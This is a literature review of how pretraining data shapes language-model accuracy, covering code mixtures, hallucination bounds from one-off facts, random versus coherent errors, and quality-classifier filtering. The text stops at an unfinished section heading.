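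Training on execution traces made the 3-billion-parameter model better at predicting them without running the code. After 10 billion tokens of traces, its predictions had an overlap score of 13.6 out of 100 with the real traces, against at most 1.1 for models trained on other parts of the corpus. But it solved only 18.9% of the HumanEval programming problems. When the training data was a mixture of 100 billion tokens, including traces raised the overlap score from 0.8 to 12.1, while the HumanEval score was 40.2% with traces and 42.7% without.

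A predicted trace is an explanation that is unusually easy to check, because a program can run the code and compare the predicted trace with the actual one line by line. The overlap score measures how accurate the traces are, but the experiments did not test whether the traces help anyone find errors in a model's answers.

### How much code to include

Code makes up part of most pretraining corpora, partly because many researchers believe it improves reasoning in other subjects. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested this by pretraining models with 374 million parameters. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from 0 to 90%. In another, they kept the web text at 132 billion tokens and added increasing amounts of code, up to half the corpus. They trained five models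 for each mixture.

They then fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`. For sentences with unfamiliar structures, the fitted trend predicts that raising the share of code from 0 to 100% would increase accuracy by about 15 points in the first series and 17 in the second.

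Code contains many matched brackets, so the models might have improved only by writing better-formed formulas. Petty and colleagues tested this by checking whether the parentheses in each output balanced. In general, more code did not help the models balance parentheses. The trend was clearly positive in only one case, where it predicted a gain of about 5 points. The models had apparently become better instead at giving each word its correct role, such as the eater or the thing eaten.

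This measures format directly but narrowly, because a formula can have balanced parentheses and still break other rules of its grammar. Fine-tuning had also trained the models on the format, so pretraining may have made little further difference.

More code also improved multi-digit arithmetic, although in the series with a fixed total the gains peaked at 40 to 50% code. More code lowered accuracy on tasks that require general knowledge or a sense of language, such as working out what a speaker implies. In these experiments, code helped most on tasks whose answers were already easy to check. A program can easily compare a formula or a sum with the right answer, but checking a claim about the world requires a source.

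In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), Liu, Bertsch and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 92 existing open models with up to 110 billion parameters. Many developers don't publish the composition of their corpus, so the researchers estimated it. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and used a classifier to sort these into categories such as web text, books and code. Where the true composition was known, the estimated and actual shares of web text had a correlation of 0.92.

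Models trained on data with more than about 20 to 25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks, and 15 to 25% seemed the best compromise. The models also differed in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish that code caused the differences. Liu and colleagues therefore pretrained several 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, and the results largely agreed with the comparison. For language tasks alone, about 8% code was best. They measured performance on benchmarks and did not examine explanations.

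The data mixture that scores best after pretraining may not produce the best assistant. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference works, then fine-tuned them on instructions. At the larger size, the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged only 0.59 across 20 benchmarks.

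They also measured confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. Confidence could help readers decide which answers to check first, but only if it is lower for wrong answers. It matched accuracy well on science questions but poorly on common-sense ones.

### Exact answers as training data

A program can generate unlimited exercises with exact answers, but such text isn't necessarily useful. In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) pretrained small 12-layer models on corpora that were 70% ordinary Python. The remaining 30% varied, and its two main sources were a set of programming instructions with solutions and 12 kinds of synthetic exercise, such as simulating a program or searching a list, with answers computed by fixed rules.

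After fine-tuning every model in the same way, Rubin counted the HumanEval problems for which at least one of 20 attempts passed the tests.

| Share of exercises in the varied part | Share of instructions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 75% | 25% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
| 25% | 75% | 22.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 19.5% |

A model trained only on ordinary Python solved 16.5% of the 164 problems. The exercises helped as a small share of the mixture, but not on their own. The best mixture beat pure instructions by only five problems, so the exact best proportions are uncertain. The instructions also had an advantage because the fine-tuning used the same dataset. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, which measures accuracy for a user who already has tests to pick out the right program.

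For 10 of the 12 kinds of exercise, seeing more examples lowered the models' prediction error on new ones, but learning the exercises well did not mean writing better programs. Rubin also tried an automatic method that gives more weight to the data expected to reduce prediction error fastest. It cut the instructions to less than 2% of the varied part, and the resulting models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points below comparable ones with fixed mixtures.

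### Which properties of code help

If code improves reasoning because it is correct and executable, damaging the code should remove the benefit. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training, so the results may not apply to pretraining.

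The study started with 120,000 coding instructions and solutions in ten programming languages, then damaged or rewrote the solutions. Some changes affected the code's structure, for example by removing all spaces and line breaks. Others affected its meaning, for example by replacing informative variable names with numbered placeholders or adding misleading comments. Others turned the code into pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English.

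Structural damage hurt performance more than changes to the meaning, especially for mathematics and code. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code except for writing programs, and even code with misleading signals remained competitive. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from regular patterns in the text and doesn't require code that runs. This weakens the argument that models learn checkable reasoning from code because code itself is checkable.

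The study also shows that accuracy and checkability don't always go together. The fine-tuned models often failed to write programs that ran, so Waheed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the programs on a scale of 1 to 10. A program that doesn't run may still contain a sensible idea and get a good grade, but it will fail a test suite.

Cheng and colleagues studied formal logic instead of code. They first trained models with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of derivations built from 247 rules of inference. Each model had to predict the next step from the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far. They then replaced the parts of each model tied to logical symbols and pretrained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

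On 17 tasks such as manipulating strings, changing word forms and reading comprehension, the model averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model without the logic stage. Starting with artificial bracket languages gave 80.3%, and simple algorithms such as sorting gave 76.8%. The choice of tasks favours early symbolic training, because the researchers kept only those on which at least one model with such training reached 80%. The difference in predicting ordinary text was small, at about 1%.

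These are again measures of accuracy. The experiment did not test the finished models on writing derivations, so it cannot show whether their reasoning was any more suitable for a proof checker.

### Accuracy, format and ease of checking

None of these studies measured how easily a person or a program could check a model's explanations.

| Study | Training stage and model size | Measure of accuracy | Measure of format |
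|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii and colleagues | Continual pretraining, 8 billion | Program tests, final answers | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | Continual pretraining, 3 billion | Program tests, overlap with real traces | None |
| Petty and colleagues | Pretraining, 374 million | Exact formulas, benchmark answers | Balanced parentheses |
| Liu and colleagues | 92 existing models, up to 110 billion | Benchmark scores | None |
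| Fan and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning, up to 1 billion | Benchmark answers, confidence | None |
| Rubin | Pretraining and fine-tuning, 12 layers | Program tests | None |
| Waheed and colleagues | Fine-tuning, up to 8 billion | Benchmark answers, a judge model's grades | A test of following instructions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pretraining, 254 million | Task answers | None |

A brief literature search found no study that measured how easily explanations can be checked after code-heavy pretraining, although one may exist. Higher accuracy would not show that explanations are easier to check, because Kirchner and colleagues found that it can come with solutions that are harder to evaluate.

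The closest result comes from prompting. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) describes a method that has a model write its reasoning as a trace of named steps, each with inputs and outputs, as if it were running a program. A parser could almost always break these traces into permitted steps, and the model invented no step names in the test cases. The parser can confirm that a step has the right form, but a step such as finding the sport for a given phrase relies on the model's general knowledge, so someone still has to check the answer.

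A direct test of pretraining's effect would compare models that differ only in the share of code in their pretraining data. Each model would explain its answers to the same questions in the same format, and researchers would measure how often and how quickly a checker found the wrong steps.

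## How repeated and consistent statements shape what a model gets right

Even if a developer removed every false sentence from a corpus, a model pretrained on the rest would still generate false statements. The number would depend partly on how often the corpus repeats each fact. Real checkers also miss some errors, and the harm from those errors depends on whether they vary at random or follow a consistent rule.

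### False statements from a true corpus

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. But if the model makes one up by combining a person, a food, a place and a day, it is almost certainly false, because most combinations never happened.

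Kalai and Vempala's argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no rule can determine. A model can learn to tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison, but it cannot work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. They assume that every document states at most one arbitrary fact, that all these facts are true, and that the documents are independent draws from the same source.

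The first step is to estimate how many facts the corpus lacks. Take n documents and remove one at random. The chance that none of the others states its fact is

M = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / n.

Let M be the fraction of documents that state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus. M estimates the probability that the next document will state a fact missing from the corpus, because a document removed at random from the corpus is no different from a new one. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 200 of 1,000 documents state a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20% of new documents should state new facts.

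The second step uses calibration. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. A model that only repeated facts from its corpus would not be calibrated, because it would give new facts a probability of zero although they make up 20% of new documents. A calibrated model therefore has to put at least about 20% of its probability on statements that are not in its corpus.

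Finally, nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

share of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / possible false statements) − 7/√n.

The model's errors come from statements it produces in place of facts missing from its training data. The number of facts it has seen once only indicates how many others are missing, not that the model gets the facts it has seen once wrong.

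The bound also does not explain errors about facts that the corpus repeats or that follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala expect most publications to appear in several places, so the bound does not explain the invented references that Niimi found in GPT-4.1's answers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of such errors.

### Abstention and a worked example

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. A training example either gives that answer or abstains, and abstaining never counts as an error. The singleton rate s is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number N of all training examples, including abstentions. With a probability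 of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives a probability above 1/E to its own responses and how often it does so for responses in the training data.

The third term is large unless the corpus is very large. For example, a corpus might contain one billion training examples about birthdays: 200 million that each give the birthday of someone who appears only once, 700 million that repeat the birthdays of better-known people, and 100 million "I don't know" responses. The singleton rate is 20%, and every question has 364 wrong answers. The table compares this corpus with one that has the same proportions but only a million examples.

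| Term | 1 million examples | 1 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| 2/E | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 11.79% | 0.50% |
| Minimum error rate if δ = 0 | 7.66% | 18.95% |

For the larger corpus, the bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, when all questions have the same number of wrong answers, some calibrated model has an error rate of at most s − s/(E + 1) + 13/√N, which is just under 20% here.

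A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly miscalibrated. It abstains every time, while only 10% of the training examples do, so δ is 0.9 and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

Pretraining is unlikely to produce such a model. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the training loss, so training tends to bring δ close to zero. Post-training has other objectives and can teach a model to abstain. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

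Filtering cannot remove these errors, because no false sentence in the corpus caused them. A reader can refute a wrong birthday if an accessible source gives the right one, but there may be no such source for obscure people.

### Changing how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by varying how often facts appear in training. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. The models learned from 10,000 film entries, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They could produce false entries by joining parts of different ones. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false entries rose from about 0 to 50%. The theory allows the share of false entries to be the lower of the two because miscalibration also rose.

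They then fine-tuned four pretrained models, with about 60 to 770 million parameters, on synthetic biographies. The models again produced fewer false statements when the biographies had fewer one-off facts. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to pretraining.

A further experiment deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some examples. T5-Small, the smallest model, trained normally for the first two-thirds of the run on data in which about 28% of the facts appeared only once. For the rest of the run, a randomly chosen 5% of the examples appeared ten times each. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%.

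Miscalibration rose and stayed high, so the model's probabilities became a worse guide to which statements were likely to be true. When the model was prompted for a particular fact, such as a birthday, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept improving.

The 40% reduction applies to biographies that the model wrote freely. Repetition concentrates probability on the repeated facts, so the model may make fewer errors partly because it writes about the same people more often, a bias that Miao and Kearns warn of. A user who asks about someone else may benefit little.

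The method was also less effective in other models. In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, repetition late in training increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10%. The experiments give reason to question removing every duplicate, but they do not establish a repetition schedule that works for all models.

Reducing the share of one-off items can also remove useful variety. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 12 and 20 billion parameters to propose materials with given properties, varying the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the models more often proposed materials that had entered a database after the researchers collected their training data. In a separate test of the larger model,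 false proposals also increased, so a model that rarely goes beyond its training data makes fewer of these errors but also fewer discoveries.

### When frequent facts crowd out rare ones

A model can also get a fact wrong even though it is in the corpus, because a competing fact appears more often. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical corpus that mentions brand A's red shoes 1,000 times as often as brand B's blue ones. A model trained on it may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand. In the paper's notation, the model should learn P(object | subject, relation) but learns something closer to P(object | relation).

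Their remedy is to find the wrong answers that a model gives too readily and lower their probability while raising that of the right ones. For each type of question, they collected the 20 answers the model produced most often. They then continued training already pretrained models by combining direct preference optimisation, with these as the rejected answers, and ordinary next-token training on the correct ones.

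A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, rose from 13.05% to 37.69%, compared with 29.97% for next-token training alone. The training used the PopQA questions themselves, so these results measure how well the model stored the answers, not whether it became more reliable about other facts. Its accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 71.80% to 66.07%.

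### Random and coherent errors

The theorems assume a corpus without errors. In real corpora, some documents contradict others, and a model has to learn from both. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied this by pretraining small models on 5,000 mathematical problems. Every problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency alone could not lead a model to favour either.

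In one corpus the errors were random. For example, a wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other corpus, each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its errors, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. A model can predict these coherent errors from the problem as easily as the right answers.

It is easy to measure the result badly. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half equally among 12 wrong ones. The correct solution then has 50%, and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution wins every comparison with a single wrong one, even though the model gives it no more probability than its frequency in the corpus. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have written:

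share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions].

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. The table gives averages of four training runs, measured on the training problems. The last column shows how often the correct solution beat the one wrong solution that appeared in the corpus with random errors.

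| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent error | Pairs won, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0% of the probability when compared with random errors but only 48.8% when compared with a coherent one. The advantage over random errors is real but modest, and it looks about four times as large in the pairwise comparison. The correct solution had no advantage over the coherent error, but the 48.8% does not show a preference for the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter texts tend to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 49.3%.

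Small models give some probability to many wrong solutions they have never seen, which lowers their scores, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they favoured random errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a corpus without errors, where the ideal score is 100%, the largest scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%.

A second corpus, in which each problem was solved either correctly or incorrectly each time it appeared, gave a similar result at 86 million parameters, with 59.4% for random errors and 50.1% for coherent ones. With this corpus, the advantage over random errors was already present at 12 million parameters.

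A model can favor a correct solution over random errors even when the errors are more common. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, a model that only matched frequencies would have given the correct solution a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%. When the errors were coherent, the more common solution usually won. With the 3.5-million-parameter model, the false solution won 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the corpus, and 90% when it made up 80%.

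The difference between random and coherent errors also affects the answers users see. Krestnikov had the models solve 500 test problems, always choosing the most probable next token, and checked the answers with an algebra program. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of this gap arises because random errors split probability among themselves, so the correct answer can rank first without having more probability overall. A user who receives only one answer still gets a correct one more often.

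### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Krestnikov's next experiment tested whether it matters that a model can predict an error. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, again trained from scratch. The wrong answers were made by adding an offset to a product, with about 17.5 possible for each problem. All of them counted in the score, whether the one in the corpus was picked at random or by a pattern. The exception was a version with one false rule, which allows only one wrong answer per problem.

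In the random version, a program picked the wrong answer at random. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset from a fixed table of ten was added to the correct answer. For example, if the table adds 3 when the last digit is 4 and subtracts 2 when it is 7, then 14 × 6 becomes 87 instead of 84, and 17 × 6 becomes 100 instead of 102. The errors look irregular, but a model that learns the table can predict them.

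The table shows the correct answer's share on new problems, for answers of equal length. As before, 50% means no preference, although a small correction can raise the no-preference value to 51.3%.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
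| By one digit and a table | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The pattern was the same at every size. When the selection depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share rose to between 47.6% and 49.2% in the two smaller models. When it depended on every number in the problem, the models never learned it, and the share was above 50%, as it was with random errors.

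At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table selects, so the results don't show that the models came to treat the table as correct. The correct answer's total share fell below 50% because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers. The models may have been shifting towards the false system or becoming less confident in the correct calculation. Krestnikov cannot tell which, because the saved results contain only ratios and the larger models' parameters no longer exist. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, so one set may have been easier to learn from.

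### A test on Wikipedia and three withdrawn claims

To test ordinary text, Krestnikov altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters on equal mixtures of original and altered text. In one version, each name was replaced with a random name of the same type. In the other, the replacements were the same everywhere, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo.

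With consistent replacements, the models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favour the true version. With random replacements the figure was 69.5 to 71.5%, but this cannot be interpreted because there are so many possible false paragraphs that a model with no preference for the truth would still give the original the higher probability in nearly every pair. The altered paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer, and too few pairs had equal lengths to correct for this. The results with consistent replacements suggest that the finding about coherent errors extends beyond mathematics, but the evidence is weaker than for mathematics.

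The revised paper withdraws three claims from its first version. The first was that models reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, the correct solution won 79% of pairs instead of 47%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The win rate rose only because the two false solutions split the false probability between them. A second test, with tables of up to 64 offsets, failed for a similar reason. The second withdrawn claim was that models favour coherent errors over the truth, a result explained by the difference in length. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

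The second test produced one exception to the general pattern. Its simplest table had a single offset, which is also a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. This rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Models may therefore favor the truth over some coherent errors, but it is unclear which properties determine this.

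The largest models tested are far smaller than leading commercial ones. For each result above a billion parameters, Krestnikov trained only two models, each on an amount of text less than half the size of its corpus. Architecture may also matter, since a 413-million-parameter model of an older design scored only 51.2% with random errors. All the evidence on learnable errors comes from one family of mathematical problems.

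### Truthful and untruthful sources

Nothing in Krestnikov's corpora indicated which solutions came from a reliable source. Real text has such clues, including names, style and other claims on the same page. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether a model can use them. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on equations, each labelled with its source. Every operation had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 was 5 and the false answer was 1.

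Seven sources, A to G, used four operations. The training data included all four operations for A, B and C, but only the first three for D to G. In one version of the corpus, A and B were usually right about every operation and C was usually wrong. In the other, A, B and C were each right about only two operations, with little overlap. Both versions contained true answers for every operation, but only the first contained a group of sources that were usually right about all four.

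Joshi and colleagues then tested the fourth operation for sources D to G. In the first version, the model gave mostly true answers for G, which had been right about the other three operations, and mostly false ones for D, which had been wrong about them. In the second version, there was no clear pattern. The model tended to give false answers for G because the most similar source in training had been wrong about the fourth operation.

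Further tests suggested that the model computed both answers and used the source to choose between them. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity just before it answered for G could recover the true answer in 100% of cases and the false one in 79%. For an unrelated operation, the rates were 46% and 24%.

There is similar evidence from post-training. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter assistant, on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58.0% of its answers to other questions truthful, up from 31.7% before fine-tuning. Those questions were about unrelated facts, so the model had probably learned to answer the way more reliable sources do.

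The data in the arithmetic experiment was simpler than real text in three important ways. A label identified each source, whereas a model trained on web pages has to infer the source from the writing. True and false answers were equally easy to compute, and the truthful sources agreed about almost everything. The experiment also does not show that a model learns what truth is, because the model may learn only which features tend to accompany true statements, and false statements can have the same features.

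### If a checker repeats one mistake

The following is an inference from these results about what could happen when a checker that consistently makes the same mistake selects a model's training text. None of the experiments used such a checker.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 problems, 200 of each of five types, and every problem has one right solution and one wrong one. A checker accepts all the right solutions and 200 of the wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate ρ⁺ is 20%. If the accepted errors are spread evenly across the types and differ from one another, accepted right solutions outnumber accepted wrong ones five to one in every type. A model trained on the accepted solutions should usually favour the right answers.

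Now suppose the checker relies on a false rule for one type of problem and accepts the 200 wrong solutions that follow it. Its error rates are unchanged, but for that type the false rule now appears as often as the correct one. In most of Krestnikov's experiments, models trained on such a mix showed no preference for the truth. If the checker also rejects the 200 right solutions because they conflict with its rule, the corpus contains only the false rule for these problems. Retraining the model on output that the same checker accepts would probably reinforce the rule, as in the statistical model of Yi and colleagues.

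A lenient checker isn't necessarily this harmful. For example, the marking software in Gupta and Joshi's survey that accepted some off-by-one answers also accepted the correct ones. The resulting errors would be coherent only if the model that wrote the solutions tended to make the same mistake. That is more likely when one model writes the whole corpus than when the text comes from many authors.

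Developers therefore need to know how a checker's errors are distributed as well as how common they are. They could sample the wrong solutions it accepted and the right ones it rejected, and look for a shared rule. A second checker would help only if it did not make the same mistake. Users would struggle to find a coherent error by asking the model the same question several times, because the answers would tend to agree. But an independent source or a well-chosen test can easily expose such an error, and one counterexample refutes the whole rule.

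## Filtering the corpus with an automatic quality score

Nobody can check every statement in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so developers who want better web text usually score each page with a quality classifier and keep the pages with high scores. The classifier learns from examples what a good page looks like, whereas syntax and style filters for code apply explicit rules. The classifier's score is a proxy for the quality developers want, and what a strict filter keeps depends on how the two differ.

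### From sample pages to a filtered corpus

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) introduces FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages drawn from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of English web text. A large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rated 460,000 sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5.

Rating every page this way would have been very expensive, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier to predict the ratings. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turns that list into a score. They fitted the formula to 410,000 of the rated pages and tested it on the other 50,000.

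The classifier then scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU hours. Penedo and colleagues rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. They chose this threshold because it best balanced performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning against performance on other tests, such as choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

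The results support filtering. Penedo and colleagues pretrained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, was 33% with FineWeb and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On the science questions of ARC, it was 46% and 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best public corpus needed about 300 billion.

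The classifier had an F1 score of 82% on the test pages. F1 combines precision, here the share of pages the classifier selected that Llama had also rated 3 or higher, with recall, the share of pages Llama had rated 3 or higher that the classifier selected. The score measures agreement with Llama, so correcting one of Llama's mistakes would lower it.

### A quality score does not measure truth

None of the scores in this section measures truth directly. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the prompt used to get ratings from Llama for FineWeb-Edu. The prompt tells Llama to award points for relevance to education, coherence, a clear writing style and suitability for schoolchildren, but has no criterion for accuracy. A well-organised page with a wrong date could get full marks unless Llama happened to lower the rating because of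 the error. The embedding model also processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so an error near the end of a long page may not affect the score.

Some labelling prompts do mention accuracy. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, asked Llama 3.1 to rate pages as low, medium or high quality by six criteria, one of which was factual reliability and the use of credible sources. But Llama gave one label for all six, so good grammar and a logical structure could make up for doubtful facts. A small classifier then learned to predict this label from only the first 512 tokens of each page.

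In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether the scores from an older kind of filter are linked to factual reliability. They rebuilt the quality filter of GPT-3, a 2020 model, from its published description. This filter learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They then used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable.

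The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With this many articles, that p-value means the shares of articles below any given score differed by at most about two percentage points, so any real difference was small. But the ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles, so comparing individually checked articles might have shown a stronger link.

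The filter did respond to topic and style. Among opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, although writing in the first person is weak evidence of whether a page is true.

### How much of a high score is error

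A simple model shows what happens when developers select pages by an imperfect score. Let

S = T + E,

where S is a page's score, T is its true value and E is the error. T can stand for whatever the developer wants from a page, such as accuracy or usefulness for training. Suppose that T and E are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero and standard deviations σ_T and σ_E. Among pages with a score of s, the averages are then

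T = s × σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²),

E = s × σ_E² / (σ_T² + σ_E²).

On average, error makes up half of a high score if the two standard deviations are equal, and four-fifths if the error's standard deviation is twice the other. The table gives the averages for the selected pages, in units of σ_T.

| Pages kept | True value, if σ_E = σ_T | Error, if σ_E = σ_T | True value, if σ_E = 2σ_T | Error, if σ_E = 2σ_T |
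|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 4.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 2.38 | 1.51 | 6.02 |

Each row keeps a tenth as many pages as the row above. With equal standard deviations, the first cut raises the average true value by 1.24, the next by 0.64 and the last by 0.50. Stricter filtering therefore has diminishing returns, but it never lowers the average true value of the selected pages. It can do harm only if the model is wrong in some way.

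The model may underestimate how common very large errors are. If they are much more common than a normal distribution allows, the error distribution is called heavy-tailed. For example, suppose that a glitch gives 1,000 of a million pages the highest scores, that these pages have an average true value of zero, and that the rest follow the model with equal standard deviations. The average true value is then 1.23 for the top 10% of pages and 1.72 for the top 1%, but zero for the top 0.1%, because those are the 1,000 pages affected by the glitch.

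A feature of the text may also raise the score while lowering the value. If a classifier favours short pages, for example, filtering might help at first by removing rambling pages, but a very strict filter would leave mostly fragments. For the average value to rise and then fall like this, the conflict has to become worse at high scores. If T and E were correlated but still jointly normal, the average value would either rise steadily with the score or fall steadily.

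Finally, the model scores each page separately, but a page's value to the corpus depends on the other pages in it. The thousandth explanation of photosynthesis adds less than the first page on a neglected subject. A strict filter can therefore select better pages and still produce a worse corpus if it removes too much variety.

### When stricter filtering made models worse

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, observed a decline of this kind. Gao filtered web text with a classifier similar to GPT-3's, using six settings that discarded between 41% and 93% of the pages, and pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each result. The stricter settings started from more raw text so that every model had 40 gigabytes of training data, which means a shortage of data cannot explain the differences.

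As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. The most strictly filtered corpus was best on almost none of the tasks, although results on several were noisy or close to chance. The error bars account only for the limited number of test questions, not for how much the results would vary if Gao retrained the model.

Gao speculates that the decline is due to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable when people use it to control an outcome. Gao refers specifically to the regressional form, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for its errors. The model S = T + E describes this effect, but with independent normal errors it predicts diminishing gains rather than a decline, so this form of the law is not enough to explain the result.

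Gao's second experiment suggests that lost variety was at least part of the cause. Gao trained two more classifiers, one to recognise text resembling books and the other text resembling medical abstracts. The share of book-like text stayed about constant until the filter had discarded some 60% of pages, and then fell sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. If the filter had favoured good writing of every kind, both shares should have risen as the junk disappeared.

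The book-like text also began to disappear before accuracy fell on LAMBADA, a task that uses passages from books. This fits the explanation, but Gao did not put the missing text back and retrain the models, which would have been a stronger test. Gao also did not examine whether a few very large errors or a conflicting feature contributed to the decline.

### Restyling a page to pass the filter

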